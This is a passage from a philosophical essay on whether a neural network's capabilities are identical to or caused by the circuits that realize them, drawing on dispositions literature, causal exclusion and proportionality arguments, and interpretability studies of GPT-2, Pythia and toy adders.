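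A vial might contain two poisons, either of which would be enough to kill someone. Paterson calls this plural realization. J. L. Mackie gave the example of a cloth that absorbs water into its fibres and also holds it in the spaces between them, so its absorbency has two bases. A lighter, by contrast, needs both its fuel and its flint, so each is only part of a basis.

To argue from causal roles to token identity, one needs a principle about tokens. Paterson suggests that two tokens are identical if they belong to the same object at the same time and have the same token causal role, which consists of everything that this particular instance could help to cause. But this principle leads to a contradiction:

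1. The vial's poisonousness and its containing D1 exist at the same time and have the same token causal role.
2. So the vial's poisonousness is its containing D1.
3. By the same reasoning, the vial's poisonousness is its containing D2.
4. So its containing D1 is its containing D2.
5. But D1 and D2 are different chemicals, so these are different.

The argument has the same form as the one about glass and salt, but it involves only one vial at one time. Restricting the identity to tokens therefore doesn't prevent the contradiction.

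### Three ways to save token identity

Paterson rejects the obvious reply that the vial's poisonousness is its containing both D1 and D2. Suppose Jones, who is completely resistant to D1, drinks from the vial and dies from D2. Smith, who is completely resistant to D2, also drinks from it and dies from D1. The vial's poisonousness helped cause both deaths. If it were the vial's containing both chemicals, both should have contributed to each death, but D1 did nothing to Jones.

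This answer assumes that a combination of properties causes something only if each property contributes. Paterson supports the assumption with the example of a door that opens for anything red, whatever its shape. If a round, red object opens the door, its redness causes the door to open, and there is no reason to attribute this to the combination of redness and roundness.

The example of the drinkers also raises a problem for Paterson's own first step. The vial's poisonousness helped kill Jones and its containing D1 did not, so the two have different token causal roles. An identity theorist could therefore reject the step and avoid the contradiction. But this would not save the identity theory, because neither chemical does everything that the vial's poisonousness does, and by Paterson's principle the poisonousness would not be identical to either.

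A different reply equates the vial's poisonousness with its containing D1 *or* D2. Paterson objects that one chemical or the other fully causes the death, so the disjunctive property has no causal role. His second objection doesn't depend on this view of causation. Someone who accepts disjunctive properties could have said from the start that elasticity in general is the property of having polymer chains, a lattice or some other suitable structure, and would not have needed to restrict the identity claim to tokens.

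The identity theorist could also say that the vial is poisonous twice over. If this means that the vial has two tokens of the same type of disposition, one identical to its containing D1 and the other to its containing D2, then containing D1 and containing D2 would have to be of the same type, and they are not. Paterson rejects the other reading, that the vial has two different dispositions, because dispositions differ only if their manifestations do. He imagines a vial of several strains of *E. coli* that all produce the same toxin but resist antibiotics in different ways. The strains would kill in exactly the same way, so the vial has one deadly disposition.

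Many philosophers would also distinguish dispositions by their stimulus, and could say that the vial has one disposition to kill people like Jones and another to kill people like Smith. Paterson answers that anyone willing to divide dispositions this finely could also have distinguished the fragility of glass from that of salt, and again would not have needed tokens. Even if the vial has these two narrower dispositions, it still has the broader disposition to kill people who drink from it, which has two bases.

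Paterson concludes only that multiple realization is no reason to prefer token identity to type identity. The higher-order view requires a poisonous thing to have at least one property that would cause death. The vial has two such properties, so it presents no difficulty for that view.

### Two mechanisms or two descriptions

A network would be like the vial if it contained two mechanisms that could each do a task without the other. Finding two circuits is not enough to show this, because a circuit is researchers' description of part of a network, and several descriptions can fit one mechanism. Two mechanics, for example, could write different lists of the parts that make the same car move.

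Ablation can help distinguish these cases. If a network has two working mechanisms, it should still succeed when researchers disable either one alone, and fail when they disable both. If the two circuits describe a single mechanism, disabling the components that either circuit describes should make the network fail.

The test needs care because two mechanisms can share parts. A lighter with two flints and one fuel tank has two ways of producing a flame, but removing the first flint and the fuel would make the second flint useless. Researchers should therefore disable only the parts that the two circuits don't share. They also need to know whether the remaining mechanism was already active before they disabled anything.

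### Self-repair after ablation

Networks can compensate for damage. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name movers take over from damaged name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the "hydra effect". According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the finding, other heads contribute more when researchers ablate an important one.

Such a backup is more like a hospital's emergency generator than like D2, the vial's other poison. The generator lets the hospital keep its lights on during a power cut, but on an ordinary day it is off and the mains supplies all the electricity. D2, by contrast, attacks an ordinary drinker's body at the same time as D1.

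A basis has to be causally operative. The backup heads in an intact GPT-2 small do little of the copying, so they hardly belong to a second basis. If researchers disable the name movers, the backup heads become part of the basis of the ability that remains. The intact model also has another disposition, to keep succeeding after this kind of damage, and the backup heads are part of the basis of that disposition from the beginning.

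The three ordinary name movers may be more like the vial. They all copy "Anna" at the same time. If any one of them could put "Anna" ahead of "Tom" with the help of the earlier heads, the model would have three bases for the same success, and they would overlap because all three include those earlier heads.

Makou and colleagues also mention later work by Dutta and others (2024) on Llama-2 7B, a much larger language model. When that model reasoned step by step, several pathways wrote the answer into the residual stream at once. One took it from the question, another from the worked examples in the prompt, and another from the reasoning the model had already written. Since these pathways were active together in the undamaged model, they are better candidates for plural realization than backup heads.

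### Circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, claim that language models normally have several circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. They searched GPT-2 small for a small set of connections that could identify indirect objects when every other connection was set to zero, and whose removal would ruin the model's performance. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

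Two of the resulting circuits, A and B, gave the right answer every time. They contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections they contain, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers found similar pairs for tasks involving grammar and computer code, with overlaps of up to 11%.

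Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not just backups, because they are active when the model runs normally. A vial without D1 is still deadly, but the model's accuracy fell to 46.2% without circuit A and 45.8% without circuit B, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. If B were a complete second mechanism that shared nothing important with A, the model should have kept working without A. The test is not conclusive, because removing A also removed the 96 connections it shares with B, and B may depend on them as the lighter depends on its fuel. Removing only A's other 1,062 connections would be a fairer test.

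Some evidence suggests that the shared connections produce much of the capability. When Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times, the circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections occurred in all 20. Yet a circuit made up of just those 11 still got over 90% of the answers right. Two circuits can therefore differ in almost all their connections and still contain the same core.

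Chen and colleagues deny that this core is indispensable. They reduced it to three connections, which run from the input to the first feedforward block, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. This chain alone was right 86.7% of the time. When they barred the search from using any of the three connections, it found no circuit for the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. But it found good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names, with one circuit for sentences that begin "Anna and Tom" and another for those that begin "Tom and Anna". Perhaps the model has narrower mechanisms for the two kinds of sentence, or perhaps more circuits pass the accuracy test because each task is easier.

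Cutting any one of the three connections in the otherwise intact model broke the chain but left accuracy above 99%, so the model does not need the chain to reach that accuracy. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so the connections must also contribute to it in some way other than through the chain.

Wang and colleagues had classified the head in this chain as a negative name mover. In the intact model it lowers the logit of "Anna", the right answer. It may succeed alone because, without the inputs that usually direct its attention, it lowers the logits of both names and lowers that of "Tom" more, since "Tom" occurs twice. If so, the three-connection circuit is sufficient for the task in isolation, but the intact model succeeds despite this head's effect. Success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is a basis of the ability in the whole network.

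Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why so many circuits exist. If each connection adds a small amount to the final scores, different sets of connections can add up to almost the same result, and the number of possible sets grows enormously with the size of the model. It is therefore unsurprising that a search can find many sets that work alone, but this does not show how many of them contribute separately when all the connections are active.

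### Two algorithms for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The study found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. It also found, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR.

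They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if at least one is but not both. The other checks whether A is 1 without B, or B without A. For each algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested a match by changing the activations of those neurons and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches with the network, 159 in total.

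The network has only 18 connections between its neurons, so most of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and the count doesn't show that it has 85 separate mechanisms. A single neuron can also fit two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0, 1 or 2, matching the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron computes OR if an activation of 1 or more counts as true, and AND if only 2 does. These interpretations divide up the activation differently, but they describe the same neuron with the same weights.

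This is underdetermination, which means the evidence does not settle which of several descriptions is right. It is compatible with token identity, because an identity theorist can say that the network's ability is whatever physical or computational state all these descriptions fit. It is a greater problem for a researcher who claims to have discovered *the* algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that underdetermination may not matter when the descriptions are equally useful for predicting and controlling the network.

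As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

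### How prompts and evaluation affect the count

To compare circuits for copying a sequence, Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They used prompts made of words from four frequency bands and a mixed set, with three samples of words for each.

The choice of prompts made a real but small difference. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Drawing new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words. About 1% of the connections that occurred with only one type of prompt appeared in all three extractions. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to at least three of the five types of prompt recovered about 99% of the circuits' performance.

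Makou and colleagues trace much of this variety to the extraction method, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal makes a large enough difference. If either of two connections is enough, the method can remove one but must then keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from the same method by changing the order in which it tested attention heads. These results suggest that networks have some interchangeable parts, such as single connections, but not that they have whole spare mechanisms.

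The way researchers evaluate a circuit can also make it seem more self-sufficient than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the connections common to all five types of prompt this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the common ones, which means the additional connections accounted for much of the accuracy. This method can't explain the results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, because Chen and colleagues kept only the connections they had selected.

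Makou and colleagues distinguish between many circuits describing the same computation and a model having several independent pathways. Their results support the first possibility and are compatible with the second. They say that only ablating several circuits could provide specific evidence of independent pathways. When they removed a single circuit, accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. None of the models therefore had a complete second mechanism for copying wholly outside the removed circuit. However, two mechanisms that shared an essential part would have produced the same result.

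### A network that might be like the vial

One network can contain two mechanisms, as the control experiment by Makou and colleagues shows. Ten small transformers had to copy after one cue and recall after another, and seven learned both tasks. In six of these seven, ablating the attention heads above the first layer disrupted copying but not recall, and ablating the feedforward blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

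These networks still differ from the vial because their two mechanisms do different jobs. After the cue for copying, the memorised answer is wrong, so neither mechanism can replace the other. The networks therefore have two capabilities with one basis each, like a penknife with a blade and a corkscrew.

Two mechanisms could replace each other if both led to the same answer. Suppose a language model reads "Paris is the capital of France" and then has to name the capital of France. It might copy "Paris" from the prompt or recall it from training. Ortu and others (2024), cited by Makou and colleagues, found that recalling a fact and using a false statement in the prompt involve competing mechanisms. If the statement is true, the same mechanisms might work in parallel.

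Different prompts could then serve the same purpose as the two drinkers. If the prompt describes an invented country, the model can only copy the name of its capital, and if the prompt asks about France without naming Paris, the model can only recall it. To test whether both mechanisms operate when the prompt names Paris, researchers could disable each one separately and then both together. If the model still answered "Paris" with either mechanism disabled but not with both disabled, and neither was only a backup for the other, its disposition to give that answer would have two bases. Identity theorists would then face Paterson's argument in the case of a single network answering a single question.

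## Whether a capability causes success or only its basis does

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, an examiner asks a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and the doctors applaud. Philosophers often cite the joke against explanations that appeal to dispositions. Saying that a model solved a problem because it can reason seems open to the same objection, since being able to reason may mean little more than being able to solve problems like that one.

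Explaining a success by citing an ability can be informative. McKitrick quotes Frank Jackson's remark that when we learn a broken glass was fragile, we learn that the cause lay in the glass's nature and not in some peculiarity of the blow. Likewise, saying that a model answered correctly "because it can add" implies that it did not find the answer in the prompt, get it from a calculator or guess it. But Jackson thinks fragility can be informative in this way without causing anything. If abilities are like fragility, only the circuits and other parts that give a model its ability cause it to succeed, never the ability itself.

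An imaginary network makes the question more definite. It adds two-digit numbers place by place, and it carries a 1 into a place only if the two digits in the place to its right add up to 10 or more, not counting any 1 carried there. It correctly gives 125 for 58 + 67, because 8 + 7 and 5 + 6 are both more than 10.

The network gets 58 + 47 wrong. The tens digits add up to only 9, so it carries nothing into the hundreds place, even though the carry from the units raises that 9 to 10. It writes 005 instead of 105. It makes this mistake whenever the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 10 or more, which happens in 360 of the 8,100 possible pairs. It gets the other 95.6% right, so we might say that it can add. If 58 + 67 was not in its training data and it answers 125, did its ability to add help cause that answer?

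### The argument from meaning

One argument that dispositions are causally idle develops Molière's joke. McKitrick sets out a version by the philosopher Ned Block:

1. A disposition is relevant to its manifestation, since people can cite it in an explanation.
2. The meanings of the words account for this relevance, because "fragile" is defined partly in terms of breaking.
3. So there is no reason to suppose that the disposition also causes the manifestation.

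At most, this removes one reason for believing in a causal connection; it does not show that there is none. As McKitrick points out, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by virtue of its meaning, but the cause of the fire did cause it. Lethal injections also cause death, even though "lethal" means that they do.

Jackson has a stronger argument, which relies on what he calls Hume's Principle:

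1. Whatever a property causes, it might not have caused. The drug in a lethal injection, for example, would be harmless under some other laws of nature.
2. If fragility caused things to break, it would do so necessarily, because nothing can be fragile without having what it takes to break.
3. So fragility does not cause things to break.

An identity theorist like Armstrong can reject step 2, because if a glass's fragility is its molecular structure, that structure could have existed without making anything break. The argument is aimed at the higher-order view, which Jackson himself holds.

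McKitrick rejects step 2 even on the higher-order view. A fragile thing must have *some* property that would make it break, but it doesn't follow that this property is always fragility. Fragility might cause the breaking in one case and not in another. This is logically correct, but it is hard to see why fragility would cause one glass to break and not the next. McKitrick's other reply is more convincing. Hume's Principle implies that something could be negatively charged without being disposed to repel other negative charges, and many philosophers doubt that this is possible. Both sides in the dispute about identity can make this reply.

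The argument from meaning is even weaker for the imaginary network's answer. If "can add" means getting about 95% of sums right, then being able to add does not guarantee the answer 125 to this particular sum, so the meaning of "can add" cannot fully explain the connection between the ability and the answer.

### The exclusion argument

A different argument comes from *Three theses about dispositions*. McKitrick calls it the "No Work" argument, because it concludes that the basis leaves the disposition nothing to do. Applied to the network, it goes as follows:

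1. The network's ability to add has a causal basis, which consists of its adding circuit and whatever else the circuit needs.
2. The ability is distinct from this basis.
3. Given the prompt, the basis is sufficient for the answer 125.
4. If certain properties are sufficient for an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. So the ability does not help to cause the answer.

Step 4 is the exclusion principle. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates its appeal with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. A boy, Douglas, points at his town at dawn and imagines he is making the lights come on and the courthouse clock strike. But the clock's wheels already guarantee that it will strike, so his pointing makes no difference. According to the exclusion argument, the ability to add makes no more difference than Douglas's pointing does.

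An identity theorist avoids the conclusion by rejecting step 2. As Friend and Kimpton-Nye note, a disposition that is identical to its realizer has the realizer's causal role, so the effect has no extra cause. On this view, the ability causes the answer 125 because the basis does.

The network's ability to add and its tendency to write 005 for 58 + 47 have the same full basis. The identity theory therefore has the awkward consequence that this tendency helped to cause the correct answer to 58 + 67.

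McKitrick finds a similar difficulty for theories on which only instances of properties are identical. A 21-pound package sets off a scale's signal for packages over 20 pounds. On such a theory, the package's weighing over 20 pounds is the same property instance as its weighing 21 pounds. So is its weighing less than 30 pounds, which would therefore also have set off the signal. An identity theorist can accept these results, since one thing can have several descriptions. But then saying that an *ability* caused the success no longer identifies which feature of the network mattered.

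Even if "the ability to add" names a different mechanism in each network, the identity theorist still has to say whether the shared property of being able to add ever causes anything. A defender of the higher-order view needs the remaining replies, and an identity theorist who wants the shared property to be a cause can also use them.

### Where exclusion would stop

The exclusion principle applies to circuits as well as abilities. The electric charges in the computer's memory chips, together with the rest of its hardware, are physically sufficient to produce the answer 125. The circuit is distinct from those charges, because the same network could run on a different computer. By step 4, then, the circuit would not cause the answer either. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to show that the circuit is the real cause has to explain why the argument doesn't also exclude the circuit.

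McKitrick makes the same point about colours. A crimson cape is also red, and anything red is also coloured. If one of these properties provokes a bull, the exclusion principle implies that the other two do not, and nothing seems to settle which one does. Counting only the most fundamental properties as causes would rule out nearly every property that people observe. McKitrick prefers to say that the package's weighing 21 pounds and its weighing over 20 pounds both set off the scale.

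Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defend exclusion by assuming that an event cannot have two operative sufficient conditions. Schaffer (2003) describes a case of overdetermination in which two rocks hit a window at the same time and shatter it, though either would have been enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer thinks such cases are routine, because even a single large rock has two halves that could each have broken the window.

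If so, overdetermination is not a problem. But the halves of a rock are separate objects, each with its own mass, and either could have hit the window without the other. The network's ability could not have produced 125 without some basis, so Schaffer's examples remove an objection to calling the ability a cause but give no reason to call it one.

Many philosophers say that this dependence makes the extra cause more acceptable, since a mental state and its physical basis are unlike two people who happen to throw rocks at the same moment. Bernstein (2016), in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, replies that distinguishing kinds of overdetermination explains very little, and that the problem is bigger than these philosophers think. *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025) argues that they are wrong to focus only on how the causes are related to each other, because it also matters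 how the causes are connected to their effect. This approach seems promising for the network, where the ability could affect the answer only through the circuit.

### Three tests for a cause

Whether the ability is a cause also depends on what a property must do to count as a cause. McKitrick considers three tests. The weakest requires that the property could feature in a causal explanation of the effect, and abilities clearly pass it.

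Under a second test, a property is causally relevant if the effect would not have occurred without it. The network probably would not have answered 125 if it had been unable to add, so its ability passes this test too. But the test also counts properties that are causally irrelevant. In an example of Block's, a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. Because of the rod's composition, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. The bomb would not have exploded without the rise in electrical conductivity, even though only the thermal conductivity was causally relevant.

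McKitrick prefers a third test. A property is a cause if it belongs to a set of properties that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature, and that would not be sufficient if any member were left out. The ability to add and the prompt form such a set for a certain *chance* of a correct answer. The basis and the prompt form another, and the test allows more than one such set.

McKitrick admits that this test also counts too many things as causes. Suppose it is true of a refrigerator that if it hums, it cools. The humming and this conditional fact are together sufficient for cooling, so the humming would count as a cause. An extra condition might exclude humming, but might also exclude abilities. McKitrick therefore concludes only that no clear account of causation yet gives a good reason to exclude dispositions.

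### Proportional causes

Yablo's reply gives a positive reason to prefer the higher-order property. *Proportionality* (2021) explains it with a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to Yablo, the target's being red caused her to peck, and its being scarlet did not, because she would have pecked at any shade of red.

Yablo says one possible cause "screens off" another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. The target's redness screens off its scarlet colour. A cause should be proportional to its effect, containing everything the effect required and no more.

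If training with a different random seed had given the network another mechanism for adding, it would still have been able to add and would probably have answered 125. The ability therefore tends to screen off the circuit from the correct answer. But the circuit, rather than the ability, accounts for the network's mistake of answering 005 to 58 + 47, since another network that can add would probably have answered 105.

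The ability is not perfectly proportional to the answer 125 either. Another network might also get 95.6% of sums right but get this one wrong. And a network that had only memorised the answer to 58 + 67 would also have written 125, so the ability to add wasn't necessary. The property most closely proportional to this one answer is the disposition to write 125 when given 58 + 67, but that explains the answer about as little as a "dormitive virtue" explains why opium causes sleep. The ability to add is much more closely proportional to a broader effect, such as the network's getting most of a thousand new sums right.

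Yablo's reply also depends on how the two properties are related. Redness does not compete with scarlet because being scarlet is a specific way of being red, and Yablo suggests that mental states are related to brain states in a similar way. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) denies this for two common theories of the mind, one of which treats mental states as dispositions. The ability to add may not fit the pattern either. Scarlet and crimson are both red and differ in colour, whereas detecting carries and comparing distances both lead to correct sums but do not differ in that respect.

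An identity theorist cannot use proportionality to favour a network's ability to add over the circuit that is its basis. If the ability *is* that circuit, neither can be present without the other, and neither screens the other off.

### A subset of the basis's powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson hold that the causal powers of a realized property are a subset of its realizer's. Suppose Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecks at a scarlet target. Being scarlet gives the target the power to make Sophie peck, and also the power to attract a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet. Being red gives it only the first power. When Sophie pecks, the target exercises a single power that belongs to both properties, so the two do not compete as causes of her pecking.

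The network's basis gives it the power to answer 58 + 67 correctly and the power to answer 58 + 47 with 005. A network can be able to add without having the second power. On the subset view, the ability could help cause correct answers but would not help cause this mistake. That fits the result of the proportionality test and doesn't require the ability to be a less specific version of the circuit.

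*Can determinable properties earn their keep?* examines whether the subset view still leads to problematic overdetermination. A defender of the view can reply that one power exercised once is not two causes, much as a soldier and his platoon can both have fired the same fatal shot.

A harder question is whether the ability has any powers of its own. On the higher-order view, to be able to add is to have some other property that would produce correct sums. The power seems to belong to that other property, and the ability seems to consist in having that property. If a defender insists that the ability also has the power, and the power is simply to produce correct sums, the explanation is again close to Molière's. The subset view therefore suits someone who already thinks of properties as bundles of powers. Armstrong does not, and he could not accept the view anyway, because he identifies the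 ability with its basis, so the ability must have all of the basis's powers.

### Program explanation

Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that higher-order properties do not cause effects but argue that they still explain them. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks as the water inside it nears boiling point. Particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature makes it almost certain that *some* molecules will be moving fast enough to do so. They say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that something will happen while the machinery produces it.

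In the same way, the network's ability to add ensures that there is some mechanism that produces mostly correct sums. Citing the ability conveys that a different mechanism would have done just as well, which a description of the circuit leaves out. This fits most closely with the higher-order view, which identifies the ability with the property of having some such mechanism.

In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez (2010) argue that Jackson and Pettit overlook a difference between higher-level and higher-order properties, and that their account works only for higher-level properties. As this distinction is usually drawn, temperature is a higher-level property because it belongs to a whole body of water but depends on the motions of its parts. Being able to add is a higher-order property of the same network that has the circuit. If Bliss and Fernandez are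 right, the flask example is a poor model for abilities.

The objection matters less if we only want to know whether the network will succeed again. If the network has the ability, it must have a suitable mechanism, and that is useful to know even if explanations that cite the ability are not independent of those that cite the circuit.

### Predicting the next answer

A test score is useful for prediction in a similar way. Suppose a tester gives the network 1,000 pairs chosen at random and it gets 956 right. The standard margin of error is

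1.96 × √(0.956 × 0.044 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

so the tester can expect it to get between about 94% and 97% of further random pairs right. The calculation does not mention causes. The score itself certainly doesn't cause the later answers, because changing the number in the tester's records would not change any of them. The basis produced the answers in the test and will produce the later ones, which is enough for the score to be a good guide. A barometer predicts rain for a similar reason, since the air pressure that moves its needle also affects the weather.

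Someone who knew the network's whole basis could predict more, because they could calculate its answer to every pair. They would know in advance that it gets 58 + 47 wrong. But this would not help them predict what a different network will do. If a company replaces the network with one trained from another seed and checks only that the new one scores at least 95%, its customers can still expect most sums to be right. A diagram of the old circuit might lead them to expect mistakes on the wrong sums.

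Knowledge of a circuit is most valuable when new problems are unlike the old ones. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that no benchmark covers everything people mean by a task. Evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm can support predictions about inputs nobody has tried. They cite Huang and others (2025), who used the internal mechanisms of language models to predict the models' answers to unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price was within a certain range, and an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to the procedure they already used.

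The algorithm has to reflect how the model works. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others (2025) that, under weak assumptions, researchers can match a network to *any* algorithm that solves its task if they allow complicated enough translations between the two. An algorithm matched this way would fit the known answers but give little reason to trust its predictions about new ones.

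The imaginary network does use its faulty rule for carrying. If it applied the same rule to ten-digit numbers, it would get only about 65% of random pairs right, because a longer sum has more places where it can miss a carry. Its score of 95.6% on two-digit numbers is not enough to predict this drop.

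## Whether capability words name a role or a mechanism

Someone who says that a network can add may mean only that it gives correct sums, or may also mean that it gets them in a certain way, for example by calculating them rather than remembering them. If only the sums matter, the network can add no matter how it produces them. If the method matters too, a researcher who studies the network's circuits may learn whether it can add, as well as how.

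### Water, jade and mousetraps

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that some words name a hidden structure even before anyone has discovered it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before chemists had discovered water's formula, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but in Putnam's view XYZ was not water even then. When people point to a glass and say "this is water", they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it may take a lot of research to find out which liquids are the same.

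Whether a stone counts as jade also depends on what it is made of. People kept calling both jadeite and nephrite "jade" after they turned out to be different minerals, but they do not call green glass jade, no matter how good the carving is.

The word "mousetrap" names a role. Something is a mousetrap because its job is to catch or kill mice. *Functionalism is a theory* (2020) points out that people can make mousetraps from almost any material and to indefinitely many designs. Functionalists think that words for mental states work the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, they hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, whatever its internal makeup.

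We can tell these patterns apart by asking how people would classify a new case. A newly discovered liquid with a different composition would not be water, however similar it seemed, but a new device that caught mice would be a mousetrap. The entries on AdderBoard are like mousetraps, because people can agree that a new network adds without comparing its mechanism with the old ones. If "add" worked like "water" and most known adders detected carries, the hand-set network, which compares distances, would only seem to add.

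Armstrong and defenders of the higher-order view could agree that whether a network can add depends on the job it does, so the mousetrap pattern does not settle whether a disposition is identical to its basis.

### A table and a procedure

Suppose one program stores a table of 10,000 sums, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99. When a user enters 58 + 67, it reads 125 from row 58, column 67. A second program adds the units, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens, as children learn to do at school.

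If neither program has a fault, they will always give the same answers to two-digit sums. Faults could reveal the difference in mechanism, which is one reason Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown. An error in the table's entry for 58 + 67 would make only that answer wrong. Even 67 + 58 would still come out right, because it has its own entry. A procedure that computed 8 + 7 as 16 would go wrong whenever it had to add an 8 and a 7 in the same column.

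Longer numbers could also reveal the difference. Given 258 + 367, the procedure can repeat its steps for one more column and write 625, while the table has no row 258. But different mechanisms don't always give different results on longer numbers. A programmer might have written the procedure to stop after two columns, and a table with a million answers would cover every pair of numbers below 1,000.

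Whether the programs share a capability depends on which disposition "can add" refers to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis would first translate an everyday phrase into one that states the stimulus and the manifestation, before asking what it takes to have the disposition. "Can add" can be translated in several ways, and the table below shows which of the programs have the disposition under four of them. It assumes that the procedure can handle a third column and that the stored table has only its 10,000 answers.

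| Stimulus | The right sum is enough | The program must also calculate the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers below 100 | both programs | the procedure only |
| Two numbers below 1,000 | the procedure only | the procedure only |

The programs therefore share one disposition and differ in three others. A shop where every sale is of two items under a pound each could use either program, and its owner might reasonably say that both can add. The owner of a furniture shop would deny that the program with the stored table can add, because furniture costs more than a pound.

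Harding and Sharadin allow for this kind of relativity. They hold that a model that only recites answers from its training data lacks the general ability, but has a more specific one in a setting where it is never asked a new question. Their non-coincidence requirement, which stops lucky or memorised successes from counting as evidence of a skill, applies only if there are possible cases in which memory and skill would give different answers. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By that reasoning, the stored table can add two-digit numbers, because it contains every two-digit sum. It also passes their test for trying to add, since replacing 23 with 24 changes its answer and swapping the two numbers does not.

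In practice, testers can rule out a stored table by sampling test inputs from a wide enough range. A table for adding two numbers of up to n digits needs 10^(2n) answers. For ten-digit numbers that is 100 billion billion answers, while the hand-set network on AdderBoard adds such numbers with 36 parameters.

In principle, however, a big enough table could match the procedure up to any given length. Only a stimulus with no limit on length would exclude every table, and it would exclude the procedure too, because every computer eventually runs out of memory. The procedure could add longer numbers if it had more memory, but so could the table if it had more answers. Extra memory would leave the procedure's rules unchanged, whereas someone would have to work out the table's new answers. This difference is a good reason to credit the procedure with a wider ability, but it depends on knowing how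 the two programs work.

### A direct and standard process

In the table's right-hand column, the process is part of the manifestation. Lewis treats fragility the same way. He requires fragile things to break by "a certain direct and standard process", so a styrofoam dish that someone tears apart does not count as fragile.

*Finkish Dispositions* treats this requirement as part of the meaning of "fragile", not a feature of dispositions in general. Lewis contrasts it with the word "lethal". In his slightly simplified account, HIV weakens the body's defences, and other infections then kill the patient. The virus does not itself attack any of the processes that keep a person alive. The infections play the same part as the person who tears up the dish, yet people call HIV a lethal virus. So "fragile" places a condition on the process that "lethal" does not. Lewis is unsure how strict this condition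 is. Calling the dish fragile might be false, or true but misleading.

Capability words could differ in the same way, but it is not obvious which process of adding would be standard. Lewis describes the standard process of breaking as the one by which fragile things most often break "actually, nowadays, and hereabouts". Electronic circuits now do most of the world's addition in binary. If frequency set the standard, a child who adds in decimal columns would be adding in a non-standard way, but few people would conclude that the child can't add.

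Directness is more useful. It excludes the model that outputs 57 because a user told it to give that answer. It also excludes a model that passes its sums to a calculator, at least if the calculator isn't part of the model. The stored table is a harder case because the program looks up 58 + 67 without help, but the answer it finds was worked out beforehand by someone else.

### Block's conversation machine

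In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the example of a very large store of answers to argue that intelligence depends partly on how answers are produced. He is arguing against a theory based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the theory, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says.

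Block imagines that a team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and outputs the fourth, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of any clever pun it makes.

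Nobody could build the machine as described. Block supposes that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences and that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, which makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. But his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The theory is meant to be an account of what intelligence is, so a single possible case of sensible conversation without intelligence would refute the theory.

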